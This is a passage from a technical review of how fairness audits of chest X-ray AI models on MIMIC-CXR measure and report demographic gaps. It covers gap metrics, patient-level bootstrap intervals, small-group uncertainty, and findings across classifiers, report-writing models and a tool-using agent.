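| Largest distance from the median | 7.5 points | 5 points | **1.5 points** |
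| Best minus worst | 8 points | 10 points | **3 points** |
| Worst group | 26% | **24%** | 31% |

Model 1 looks best in an audit that compares only Black and White patients, because its problem is with Asian patients. Model 3 has the smallest spread, but it misses more illness in every group than the other models do in any group. An audit should therefore publish each group's rate along with the gap.

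The distance from the median keeps its sign, so it shows which groups do worse. But with an odd number of groups, the middle group's gap is always zero, no matter how badly the model does on it. The difference between the best and worst groups is never negative and doesn't show which groups they are, so Lotfinia and colleagues name them separately.

Some audits compare each group with the whole test set instead. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) does this on MIMIC-CXR. With this method, the largest group looks close to average because it contributes most to the average. If a model misses 20% of illness in White patients and 30% in Black patients, and White patients have 80% of the abnormal X-rays and Black patients the rest, the overall rate is 22%. The gap is then 2 points for White patients and 8 for Black patients, although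 the two groups differ by 10.

### Gaps that need no threshold

AUROC, also called AUC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counted as half. An AUROC gap is the difference between two groups' AUROCs, and it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Take six invented X-rays from each of two groups:

| | Scores with the finding | Scores without it | AUROC | Caught at a threshold of 0.45 | False alarms |
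|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 8/9 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Group B | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 8/9 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In each group, the X-ray with the finding scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC gap is zero. Yet the model misses a finding only in group B, whose scores are lower overall. An AUROC gap compares how well the model ranks X-rays within each group, so it can't replace a comparison of error rates if a hospital will use the model with a threshold.

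### What repeated training covers

The early audits published 95% confidence intervals that covered only one source of uncertainty, the randomness in training. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same network five times with different random seeds, then reported the average rate and an interval based on the variation among the five models.

Such an interval estimates how much the result would change if the team trained the model again, but not how much it would change with different patients, because all five models were tested on the same set. Training 50 models instead of five would normally make the interval narrower, even with the same test patients.

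This matters a lot for small groups, though little for overall performance because the test set is so large. If a group has ten abnormal X-rays and all five models miss the same three, the underdiagnosis rate is 30% with an interval of zero width, even though another ten patients could easily have given 10% or 50%.

### Resampling patients

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty that comes from which patients are in the test set is the bootstrap, which simulates new test sets from the existing one. Lotfinia and colleagues built each simulated set by drawing patients at random from their test set, with replacement, until it had as many patients as the original. Each time they drew a patient, they included all of that patient's images. They recalculated the group rates on each of 1,000 simulated sets, without retraining the models or changing the thresholds. The 95% interval spans the middle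 95% of the results.

Audits should draw patients rather than single images, because treating images from the same patient as independent makes the interval too narrow. If a patient has 20 X-rays that all show the same enlarged heart, a model that misses it once will probably miss it many times, so those 20 images contain much less information than images from 20 people.

Lotfinia and colleagues estimated how large a gap chance alone would produce, both by resampling patients and by treating images as independent. The typical estimate was larger when they resampled patients, by a factor of 2.1 for false positive rates, 1.4 for true positive rates and 1.2 for AUROC.

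They also shuffled the recorded race among patients 100 times, so that any gap between the groups was due to chance. A sound test should then find a significant gap about 5% of the time. For false positive rates, resampling patients found one 5.2% of the time, while treating images as independent found one 52% of the time.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) resamples patients for its overall rates, but its subgroup tests don't keep a patient's cases together, so its subgroup intervals may be too narrow if many patients contributed several cases.

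An alternative is to keep one image per patient. Sutariya and Petersen did this with MIMIC-CXR, choosing an X-ray with the most disease labels for each patient. This makes the images independent, but it leaves only 41,168 of them and favors X-rays taken when patients were sickest. Choosing at random would avoid that bias.

### A small group: Native American patients

Native American patients account for 0.29% of the images with a recorded race in the 2021 audit. About 73% of images had a recorded race, so the test set of 36,421 images should contain about 77 X-rays of Native American patients (36,421 × 0.73 × 0.0029). *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports that 33% of studies have the No Finding label. If that share holds for these X-rays, about 52 of the 77 have an abnormality.

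Suppose the model misses 13 of the 52, an underdiagnosis rate of 25%. For a rate *r* based on *n* independent X-rays, the standard error is

SE = √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*) = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 52) = 0.06

An approximate 95% interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 13% to 37%. The Wilson interval is 15% to 38%. It is more reliable for small samples, and Sutariya and Petersen use it.

Both intervals are too narrow, because the X-rays are not independent. If these patients have the average number of images each, there are only about 14 patients. Multiplying the margin by 2.1, the ratio that Lotfinia and colleagues found for false positive rates, gives an interval of about 0% to 50%. This correction is rough, but it shows that the test set provides almost no information about how well the model works for Native American patients.

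The same calculation for other groups, again assuming a 25% underdiagnosis rate, gives these margins:

| Group | Test images | With an abnormality | Margin, independent images | Margin, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,000 | 12,100 | ±0.8 points | ±1.6 points |
| Black | 4,900 | 3,300 | ±1.5 points | ±3 points |
| Hispanic | 1,700 | 1,100 | ±2.5 points | ±5 points |
| Asian | 860 | 580 | ±3.5 points | ±7 points |
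| Native American | 77 | 52 | ±12 points | ±25 points |

The standard error of a gap between two groups is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), so the smaller group largely determines it. If the rate is 25% for Native American patients and 20% for White patients, the gap is 5 points, with an interval from about −20 to +30 points.

Estimates for a single disease are even less precise. About 7% of studies have a pneumonia label, which would mean only five or six pneumonia X-rays from Native American patients. One more missed case would lower their true positive rate by almost 20 percentage points. In *CheXclusion*, pneumonia had the largest race gap of any finding, 44 points between the best and worst of six groups. If Native American patients were one of those two groups, much of that gap could be noise.

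Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) left out subgroups with 15 or fewer members. That cut-off is low, because with 16 abnormal X-rays the margin of error is 21 percentage points before any correction for repeated images. But a higher cut-off would remove more groups from the audit. Lum, Zhang and Bower warn in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) that excluding small groups may further marginalize the people in them.

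A larger test set would narrow the margin, but MIMIC-CXR has only about 790 images of patients recorded as Native American, of which perhaps 530 are abnormal. Even if an auditor tested a model on every one, the corrected margin would be about 8 points.

### The official test set and random splits

MIMIC-CXR-JPG has a recommended split into training, validation and test images. The official test set has 5,159 images from only 293 patients, an average of nearly 18 each. It contains every study of the patients for whom a radiologist had checked at least one report. The sampling favored reports with disease so that rare findings would be included. As a result, 98.3% of these patients have a finding, compared with 68.4% in the training set.

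This test set is too small for most race comparisons. If its racial mix is like that of the rest of the database, it has at most about nine Asian patients and one Native American patient.

Auditors therefore often make their own random splits by patient, so that nobody is in both the training and test sets. The test set in the 2021 audit is seven times as large as the official one. Lotfinia and colleagues used 44,636 frontal images from 11,179 patients.

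But the official test set has two advantages. Johnson and colleagues released a radiologist's labels for its reports in version 2.1.0, so auditors don't have to rely on software to label them. The official set also gives developers a common set of images to keep out of training, whereas a new random test set may contain images that a public model was trained on. Of the MIMIC-CXR test images that Lotfinia and colleagues used, 91% were in the pretraining data of RAD-DINO, one of the models they tested. They repeated their main race comparisons without the two models whose pretraining data overlapped with the test set and reached the same conclusions.

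### Groups defined by two attributes

For a group defined by two attributes, such as Black women, the underdiagnosis rate has the same formula with a narrower condition:

FPR(*s*, *t*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | *s*, *t*, Y = 0)

where *s* is the value of one attribute and *t* the value of the other. The difficulty is the number of patients left. Black patients in the youngest age group of the 2021 audit, labeled 0 to 20, would have about 110 test images if their ages are distributed like everyone else's. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, 37% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 lack the No Finding label. At that share, about 40 of the 110 would be abnormal. The margin for a 25% underdiagnosis rate would be 13 points, or 28 after correcting for repeated images.

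Having more groups also inflates the best-minus-worst gap. Suppose a model has the same true error rate in every group, and each group's measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. The gap an auditor would see on average is:

| Number of groups | Example | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | sex | 3.4 points |
| 6 | race | 7.6 points |
| 12 | race and sex | 9.8 points |
| 30 | race and five age groups | 12.3 points |

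In practice the increase would be steeper, because splitting the same patients into more groups raises each group's standard error. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a model is less fair by race and age than by sex. Lum and colleagues showed through mathematics and simulation that all six summary measures they examined, including best minus worst, overestimate the true differences.

An ordinary bootstrap interval doesn't solve this problem, because resampling adds more chance variation to what is already in the data. In a simulation by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally sized groups and no true differences, the usual 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero.

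They propose subtracting the part of the variance that comes from sampling:

corrected variance = variance of the group rates − average of SE²

For example, rates of 20%, 24%, 26% and 30% have a variance of 17.3. If each rate has a standard error of 3 points, subtracting the average squared error of 9 leaves 8.3, so the estimated standard deviation between groups falls from 4.2 to 2.9 points. For bootstrap intervals, the researchers subtract a larger amount to allow for the extra variation from resampling. These intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time in the same simulation. For X-rays, the standard errors would also have to allow for repeated images.

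Lotfinia and colleagues compare the observed gap with the gap expected by chance. They subtract each group's rate in the original test set from its rate in each simulated test set, which removes any real difference between the groups. The best-minus-worst gap that remains is due to chance. In MIMIC-CXR, chance alone would produce a median race gap in false positive rates of 3.8 points, far below the 12 points they observed. For AUROC, the median gap was 0.060 and chance alone would give 0.046, so most of the apparent gap could be noise. No AUROC gap was significant, but the analysis would often have missed gaps smaller than about 0.08.

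They also checked a result from the 2021 audit, a 12.2-point difference in underdiagnosis rates among four groups defined by race and sex. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.7 points if all images were independent, or 3.6 after correcting for repeated images, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest of the four groups had 1,152 abnormal X-rays, so this check doesn't extend to the much smaller groups in the same audit.

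### Many comparisons

Six race groups form 15 pairs, and with 14 labels an auditor could make 210 comparisons. If the model treated all groups equally, about ten of these would still be significant at the 5% level. Auditors use several corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) applies it to AUROC gaps for 13 labels, which amounts to using 99.6% intervals in place of 95% ones.
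- **Holm–Bonferroni** applies the strictest limit to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step. It gives the same protection and misses fewer real gaps.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports as significant. Lotfinia and colleagues use it because they test hundreds of models.

*CheXclusion* used a Bonferroni correction for 33 tests of whether a group's gap was related to its share of patients with each disease. It calculated intervals for the gaps themselves from the five training runs.

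An auditor can also make fewer comparisons. Sutariya and Petersen test each group only against patients who differ on every attribute that defines it. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This requires one test per group, but it leaves out men under 25 and women aged 25 and over. If the test shows a gap, the auditor can't tell whether sex, age or the combination is responsible.

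### Using unlabeled X-rays

Radiologists' labels are expensive, so an audit that relies on them may have only a few hundred X-rays. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) also use X-rays for which the patient's group is known but the disease label is missing. Within each group, they use the labeled X-rays to estimate how likely the disease is at a given model score, accounting for other information such as age. They then use these estimates to give each unlabeled X-ray a probability of disease.

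Suppose three unlabeled X-rays have disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the model flags only the first. The expected number of diseased X-rays is 1.6 in total and 0.9 among those flagged, so the estimated true positive rate is 0.9 / 1.6, or 56%. With thousands of unlabeled X-rays, this kind of estimate can be much more precise than one from the labeled X-rays alone.

The researchers tested the method on Stanford's CheXpert data, comparing how well a model detected enlarged hearts in men and women. They had 500 labeled and 64,740 unlabeled images, one per patient. The method reduced the variance of the true positive rate gap by 61%, which makes the interval about 37% narrower. For the false positive rate gap, they report a 56% reduction, but their efficiency figure of 1.97 corresponds to 49%.

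The method would be harder to use with the radiologist's labels in MIMIC-CXR because it assumes that the labeled X-rays are a random sample, while the official test set deliberately includes more disease. It also currently compares only two groups, and each needs enough labeled X-rays to estimate the probabilities. In a simulation with 100 labeled cases, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should. The official test set has at most one or two Native American patients, which would leave almost no data for estimating their probabilities.

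## What audits using these labels have found

Audits on MIMIC-CXR have repeatedly found that chest X-ray classifiers miss illness more often in Black, female and younger patients when one threshold applies to everyone. With AUROC as the measure, the race gap mostly disappears and the age gap can reverse. Newer audits cover models that write reports or answer questions, and their results for race look different.

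### The first audits

In *CheXclusion* (2020), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a 121-layer network to detect the 14 MIMIC-CXR labels. They compared its true positive rates across two sexes, five age groups, six race groups and three insurance types. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Most often below the others |
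|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 7.2 | 1.1 (edema) | 15.1 (enlarged cardiomediastinum) | Women |
| Age | 24.5 | 9.1 (support devices) | 44.0 (enlarged heart) | Under 20 and 20–40 |
| Race | 22.6 | 11.9 (No Finding) | 44.0 (pneumonia) | Hispanic |
| Insurance | 10.0 | 2.1 (support devices) | 19.0 (other pleural findings) | Medicaid |

With an average race gap, the model might catch 70% of cases in one racial group and 47% in another. The true differences are probably smaller, because the rates for Native American patients, one of the six groups, come from very few X-rays.

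The ranking of the race groups is also uncertain. Hispanic patients were below the median on 9 of 13 findings, and White patients were at or above it on 9 of 13. Three of the six groups normally fall on each side of the median, so with an unbiased model each group would be below it about half the time. If each finding were a coin toss, a given group would be below the median on at least 9 of 13 findings about 13% of the time, so one of the six could easily reach that count by chance.

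The researchers also tested whether the model did worse on a finding when a group made up a smaller share of the patients who had it. This relation was significant for only 6 of 33 groups, which suggests that adding more patients from a group would not reliably close its gap. A model trained on three hospitals' data had smaller average gaps, 4.5 points for sex and 21.5 for age, but it covered only the eight labels the datasets share, so its gaps aren't directly comparable with those of the 14-label model.

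In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found higher underdiagnosis rates in Black, Hispanic, female and Medicaid patients, and in the youngest age group. Rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and some of the highest rates were among the youngest patients who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates.

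Compared with all patients who had an abnormality, those the model missed were also more likely to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. The model therefore seems more likely to miss some findings than others, and a group's underdiagnosis rate depends partly on which findings its patients have.

The 2021 audit measured the same MIMIC-CXR networks as *CheXclusion* in a different way, using the same division into training and test images, so it does not independently confirm the *CheXclusion* results. Data from other hospitals gave mixed support. Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates at Stanford, but in images from the National Institutes of Health, the rates were highest for men and patients over 80. The rate for the over-80s there came from only 37 images.

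Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues expected their results to hold for any algorithm, because the disparities probably come from the data. Critics have since argued that differences in disease prevalence and label quality make their cause hard to establish.

### Attempts to remove the gaps

The next question was whether a different training method could produce a fairer model. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* compared ordinary training with nine alternatives, using separate models for No Finding, fracture and collapsed lung. The alternatives fall into three types:

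- **Balancing** shows the model smaller groups more often during training, or trains a separate model for each group (two methods).
- **Equalizing** tries to make the model's scores similar across groups among patients with the same disease label (four methods).
- **Worst-group training** gives more weight to groups or images on which the model does badly (three methods).

With ordinary training, the No Finding model missed more illness in Black patients than in White patients at the same threshold. It also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, as in the 2021 audit. But AUROC and calibration error (how far predicted probabilities are from the true frequencies) did not differ significantly between the two groups.

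No method did better for the worst-off group than simply sampling smaller groups more often during training. This sometimes improved on ordinary training, mainly in AUROC.

To equalize error rates, the researchers gradually increased the penalty for differences between groups in three of the four methods. A strong enough penalty made the true positive and false positive rates equal, but for all groups AUROC fell sharply and the predicted probabilities became less accurate.

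Suppose ordinary training gives a model that misses 20% of illness in White patients and 25% in Black patients. An equalized model that misses 28% in both groups has no fairness gap, but it leaves more patients in each group undiagnosed. The researchers therefore favor judging a model by its performance on the worst-off group rather than by the size of the gap.

The researchers chose each equalizing method's settings by AUROC in the worst-off group, which favored weak penalties, so the main comparison doesn't show how far these methods can reduce a gap. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the researchers seem to have resampled individual images rather than patients.

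### Models that learn from reports

CheXzero needs no disease labels for training, so it could in principle avoid some of the bias in those labels. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested whether it was fairer. Only some of their comparisons used MIMIC-CXR.

| Comparison | Data |
|---|---|
| CheXzero's fairness gaps and radiologists' gaps | 666 images from CheXpert; 5,323 from VinDr, in Vietnam |
| Missed illness by race, sex and age | 357,167 MIMIC-CXR images |
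| Ability to identify race, sex and age from an image | 480 MIMIC-CXR images |
| CheXzero and a classifier trained on disease labels | MIMIC-CXR test images and four other datasets |
| Fairness gaps for 48 findings | 39,053 images from PadChest, in Spain |

The best-known result is that CheXzero had larger gaps between demographic groups than board-certified radiologists did, despite similar accuracy. That result does not come from MIMIC-CXR. The race comparison uses only CheXpert, because VinDr has no race data. About 5% of all CheXpert images are of Black patients, so a sample of 666 images would contain only about 36 of them. That is too few to estimate precisely how often the model or the radiologists miss a given finding in Black patients.

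On MIMIC-CXR, Yang and colleagues found higher underdiagnosis rates in Black patients, women and patients aged 18 to 40. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups with higher underdiagnosis rates again had fewer false alarms.

These gaps may differ from those a hospital would see with new patients. CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR, and the group sizes in the results match those of the whole dataset, so most of the test images were probably also in its training data.

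The comparison with an ordinary classifier is cleaner, because it used only MIMIC-CXR images that neither model had seen in training. The two models had similar AUROCs for No Finding, 0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the classifier. CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps on these images, but the classifier generally had smaller gaps on the other datasets, so training without disease labels doesn't reliably make a model fairer.

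*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models, including CheXzero, that learned to match X-rays with text, following the design of OpenAI's CLIP. It tested them on six findings in 8,950 MIMIC-CXR images. Average AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.83.

Performance varied with age in all six models. Differences by race and sex were smaller, except that results for Asian patients were often much better or much worse than for others. Sourget and colleagues attribute this to the small number of Asian patients with each finding. Results for patients aged 18 to 25 were unstable for the same reason.

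The test images may overlap with the models' training data here too. The paper describes its 8,950 test images as part of MIMIC-CXR's original test split, which it says has 30,359 images. The official test set has only 5,159, so at least 3,791 of the paper's test images must come from elsewhere in the database.

### Rare findings

Most audits cover the usual 14 labels. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of MIMIC-CXR with 40 labels and focused on the 13 rarest, which each had between 48 and 454 positive cases among 78,946 test images.

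The researchers first set thresholds by maximizing the F1 score, a standard method. They then lowered the same model's thresholds for rare findings to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-off group. The only limit was that at least 5% of positive outputs had to be correct. The table gives the share of rare findings that the model missed.

| | Standard thresholds | Lower thresholds |
|---|---|---|
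| All patients | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Worst-off sex | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Worst-off age group | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Worst-off race group | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Worst-off insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% |

With lower thresholds, the model missed fewer rare findings in every worst-off group, but the improvement was larger for the average patient in each comparison. The gap between the worst-off race group and all patients grew from 7.9 to 13.9 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at that gap would conclude that the change made the model less fair.

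The improvement also raised the number of rare findings the model flagged from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies, or roughly 28 extra flags to review for each additional case caught. A stricter limit, which required at least 10% of positive outputs to be correct, raised the number of flags only to 7.1 per 100 studies and still reduced the overall miss rate to 81.1%.

Changing the training method had much less effect. A version that gave more weight to rare findings in small groups missed 94.5% in the worst-off race group, compared with 96.0% for ordinary training. In the worst-off age group, it missed 98.3%, compared with 94.9%.

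It is hard to tell how much of the difference between groups is real. Pham and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the MIMIC-CXR results and don't name the worst-off groups. Asian patients account for about 3% of MIMIC-CXR images with a recorded race, so a finding with 48 cases would have only one or two in that group, too few for even a 100% miss rate to mean much.

### Models that write reports

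A report-writing model produces a paragraph about the X-ray, so an auditor can't simply count correct and incorrect labels. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) scored each generated report against the radiologist's report. One of their measures, GREEN, uses a language model to find clinically significant errors. Another, RadGraph-F1, measures how well the findings and their locations match. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

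The existing models tested almost always scored highest for Black patients. None scored highest for White patients, although they are by far the largest group in the training data.

This result may be compatible with the classifier audits because the measures are different. A report loses points both for leaving out a finding and for inventing one. In Black patients, classifiers miss more illness but raise fewer false alarms. If report-writing models do the same, Black patients' reports could score higher overall while still leaving out more findings. Counting omissions and invented findings separately for each race group would show whether they do.

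Differences in health could be another explanation, since reports on normal X-rays use standard phrases that a model can easily reproduce. But Black patients in the test set were not obviously healthier. Their reports mentioned fluid around the lungs 82% of the time, compared with 78% for White patients.

The race results are also imprecise. The paper's group counts total 2,000 test reports, including 1,381 for White patients, 427 for Black patients, 77 for Asian patients and 51 for Hispanic patients. Bhosale and colleagues warn that differences between the best and worst groups vary widely when they resample the data.

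FairLLaVA also introduces a method of the same name for reducing the gaps. During training, a small classifier predicts the patient's race, age and sex from the model's internal representation of the X-ray, and the method adjusts the model to make those predictions harder. The table compares it with LLaVA-Rad, the best existing model in the study, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model.

| Model | Overall GREEN score | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
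|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

FairLLaVA had smaller age and sex gaps than LLaVA-Rad, but a larger race gap. The race gap was smaller with RadGraph-F1, at 3.5 points instead of 6.2. It was also smaller with GREEN, at 4.8 instead of 6.3, when the researchers compared race groups only among patients of the same sex and age group. Part of the overall race gap may therefore reflect differences in age and sex.

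Qwen has the smallest gaps because its reports are poor for everyone. To avoid rewarding this, Bhosale and colleagues combine quality and fairness in one number:

equity-scaled score = overall score / (1 + gap)

This formula has a serious weakness, because the ranking can depend on whether scores run from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. On the 100-point scale, Qwen gets 16.1 / 2.9 = 5.6 for race and FairLLaVA gets 34.3 / 11.0 = 3.1, so Qwen looks better. On the 1-point scale, Qwen gets 0.161 / 1.019 = 0.16 and FairLLaVA gets 0.343 / 1.10 = 0.31, so FairLLaVA looks better. Reporting the overall score and the gap separately avoids the problem.

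### Agents that use several tools

*DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) audited MedRAX, an agent that answers questions about X-rays. Its language model decides which specialized programs to run, such as a classifier or a report generator, and combines their outputs into an answer. The researchers tested five language models in this role.

The MIMIC-CXR part of the audit used 400 studies, balanced by sex and by age under or over 60, and 2,000 multiple-choice questions. It did not compare race groups. The paper's headline figure, a 20.8-point gap in equalized odds between age groups, comes from a different set of questions based on published European teaching cases.

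On the MIMIC-CXR questions, the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups were small. The agent was most accurate with Qwen3-VL, answering 55% of questions correctly, with gaps of 2.2 percentage points for both sex and age. With Ministral-3, the least accurate model, the age gap was 3.6 points.

Chance could explain gaps of this size. With 1,000 questions per group and an accuracy of about 50%, two groups with no true difference would differ by 1.8 points on average. Averaging over bootstrap resamples, as the researchers seem to have done, raises this to about 2.5 points. Each study supplied five questions, so the answers are not independent, which probably makes chance differences even larger.

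Xu and colleagues also looked for differences at each step of the agent's work. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, accuracy differed most between groups when the agent used its visualization tool. After using that tool, the agent was more likely to run the classifier again if the patient was male. Equal accuracy in the final answers can therefore hide differences in how the agent reached them, although it is unclear whether these differences would harm patients.

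### Patterns across models and measures

The 2021, 2022 and 2025 audits all found that, at a shared threshold, models missed more illness and raised fewer false alarms in Black patients than in White patients. This supports Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' prediction that the choice of algorithm would matter little.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested the prediction more directly. Their models combine an encoder, which turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, with a simple classifier that detects a finding from those numbers. Besides their 117 main models, they built 299 more from 22 encoders trained in different ways and one left untrained. They trained some of the encoders on equal numbers of patients from each race group. As in the main models, race groups differed significantly in false positive rates but not in AUROC. This was true even with the untrained encoder, so the way an encoder is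 trained is unlikely to be the main cause.

All of these audits use X-rays from the same Boston hospital, however, so the same groups may not be worse off elsewhere.

In audits for racial bias, the choice of measure matters more than the type of model. An audit that uses only AUROC, such as *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, misses differences in error rates.

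For age, the choice of measure can change which group looks worse off. The 2021 and 2025 audits found more missed illness in younger patients, but the 2022 study found a much lower AUROC in older patients. Both can be true of the same model, as these invented No Finding scores show. The model outputs No Finding when the score is above 0.5.

| | Scores of normal X-rays | Scores of abnormal X-rays | AUROC | Illness missed | False alarms |
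|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 9/9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Older patients | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.45, 0.2, 0.1 | 7/9 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The model separates normal from abnormal X-rays perfectly in younger patients, but it misses an illness because these patients' scores are higher overall. In older patients, it separates normal from abnormal X-rays less well but misses no illnesses.

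Age gaps also tend to be larger than race gaps, and sex gaps are usually the smallest, partly because sex has only two groups. *CheXclusion* and the LLaVA-Rad results both follow this order.

### Which results are comparable

The audits define their groups differently:

| Audit | Race groups | Age groups | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CheXclusion* | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American, Other | 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, over 80 | True positive rate |
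| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021 | Same six | Same five | Underdiagnosis rate |
| *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* | White, Black, Other | 18–40, 40–60, 60–80, over 80 | AUROC, error rates, calibration |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | White, Black, Asian, Other | 18–40, 40–60, 60–80, over 80 | Underdiagnosis rate |
| Sourget and colleagues | Include White, Black, Asian | From 18–25 to over 80 | AUROC, precision and recall |
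| Pham and colleagues | Not defined | Not defined | Miss rate in the worst-off group |
| Bhosale and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Other | Under 45, 45–65, over 65 | Report scores |
| Xu and colleagues | None | Under 60, 60 and over | Accuracy, equalized odds |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic | Under 40, 40–59, 60–79, 80 and over | AUROC, error rates |

The underdiagnosis results for Black and White patients are the easiest to compare across the 2021, 2022 and 2025 audits, because all three define these groups in nearly the same way. But only the direction of the gap is comparable, not its size, because the audits set their thresholds differently. The 2021 audit chose its threshold by F1 score, the 2022 study used a nominal value for illustration, and the 2025 audit maximized the sum of the true positive and true negative rates. The reference group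 can also differ; for example, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), an audit of general-purpose chest X-ray models, measures each gap from the largest group.

Results for "Other" are not comparable between most audits. In the 2025 audit, Asian and Other patients together make up 23.4% of MIMIC-CXR images, close to the 23.7% for Other in the 2022 study. The 2025 Other group therefore probably also includes many patients with no recorded race.

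The 2022 and 2025 audits used the same age groups, so their age results are directly comparable. The 2021 audit used age at first admission, so its results require more caution.

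## Testing whether a model reads race or age from the image

Besides grouping a model's outputs by recorded race or age, researchers train models to predict these labels from the image. If a network can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, a disease classifier might use the same signal in its diagnosis. Researchers call such a signal a shortcut, a pattern that exists in the training data but has no medical basis.

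The direct test is to train a whole network to predict race from the image. A researcher can also take a network that already detects disease, freeze its weights, and train a small classifier to predict race from its features, which are the numbers its second-to-last layer produces for each X-ray. The 121-layer network that several audits use produces 1,024 features per image. Researchers score both tests by AUROC on patients held out of training. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

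### Networks can predict recorded race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained whole networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a chest X-ray collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The MIMIC-CXR data had 228,915 images from 53,073 patients. The study compared White, Black and Asian patients. It left out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the hospitals differed in how they recorded them.

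The table gives the AUROC for telling each group from the other two.

| Trained on | Tested on | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.948 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Emory | 0.914 | 0.983 | 0.975 |
| Emory | MIMIC-CXR | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

The paper's summary of experiments lists slightly lower values for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, 0.97 for the same type of network and 0.94 for another. All of these values are far higher than radiologists can achieve. In their 2025 audit, Yang and colleagues found that a classifier using CheXzero's features also beat three radiologists at identifying demographic attributes.

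Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from disease labels alone, MIMIC-CXR | 0.54–0.61 |
| Different diseases | Use only No Finding images, MIMIC-CXR | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image, MIMIC-CXR | 0.96 |
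| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these factors accounts for an AUROC of 0.98. The signal was also spread across the image. Networks usually performed almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and they still did better than chance on images of only 4 × 4 pixels.

However, a network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with the same mix of diseases in each group reached only 0.75. The score may be low because balancing the diseases left too few training images, but this result is more consistent with disease being a partial explanation than the others are.

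### How the hospital takes the image

Gichoya and colleagues assumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients in the same way regardless of race. Lotter challenged this in *Nature Communications* in 2024, finding that image acquisition settings influence race prediction. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) describe these settings, including the view, as major contributors to this. If patients of one race are X-rayed in bed more often, the view is a clue to race.

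Differences in view between racial groups can also create a fairness gap, even if the model doesn't use race. In an invented example, a model with a single threshold misses 30% of abnormal X-rays taken standing and 15% of those taken in bed. Using a separate threshold for each view brings both rates to 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays taken standing | 40% | 60% |
| Underdiagnosis rate, one threshold | 21% | 24% |
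| Underdiagnosis rate, a threshold for each view | 20% | 20% |

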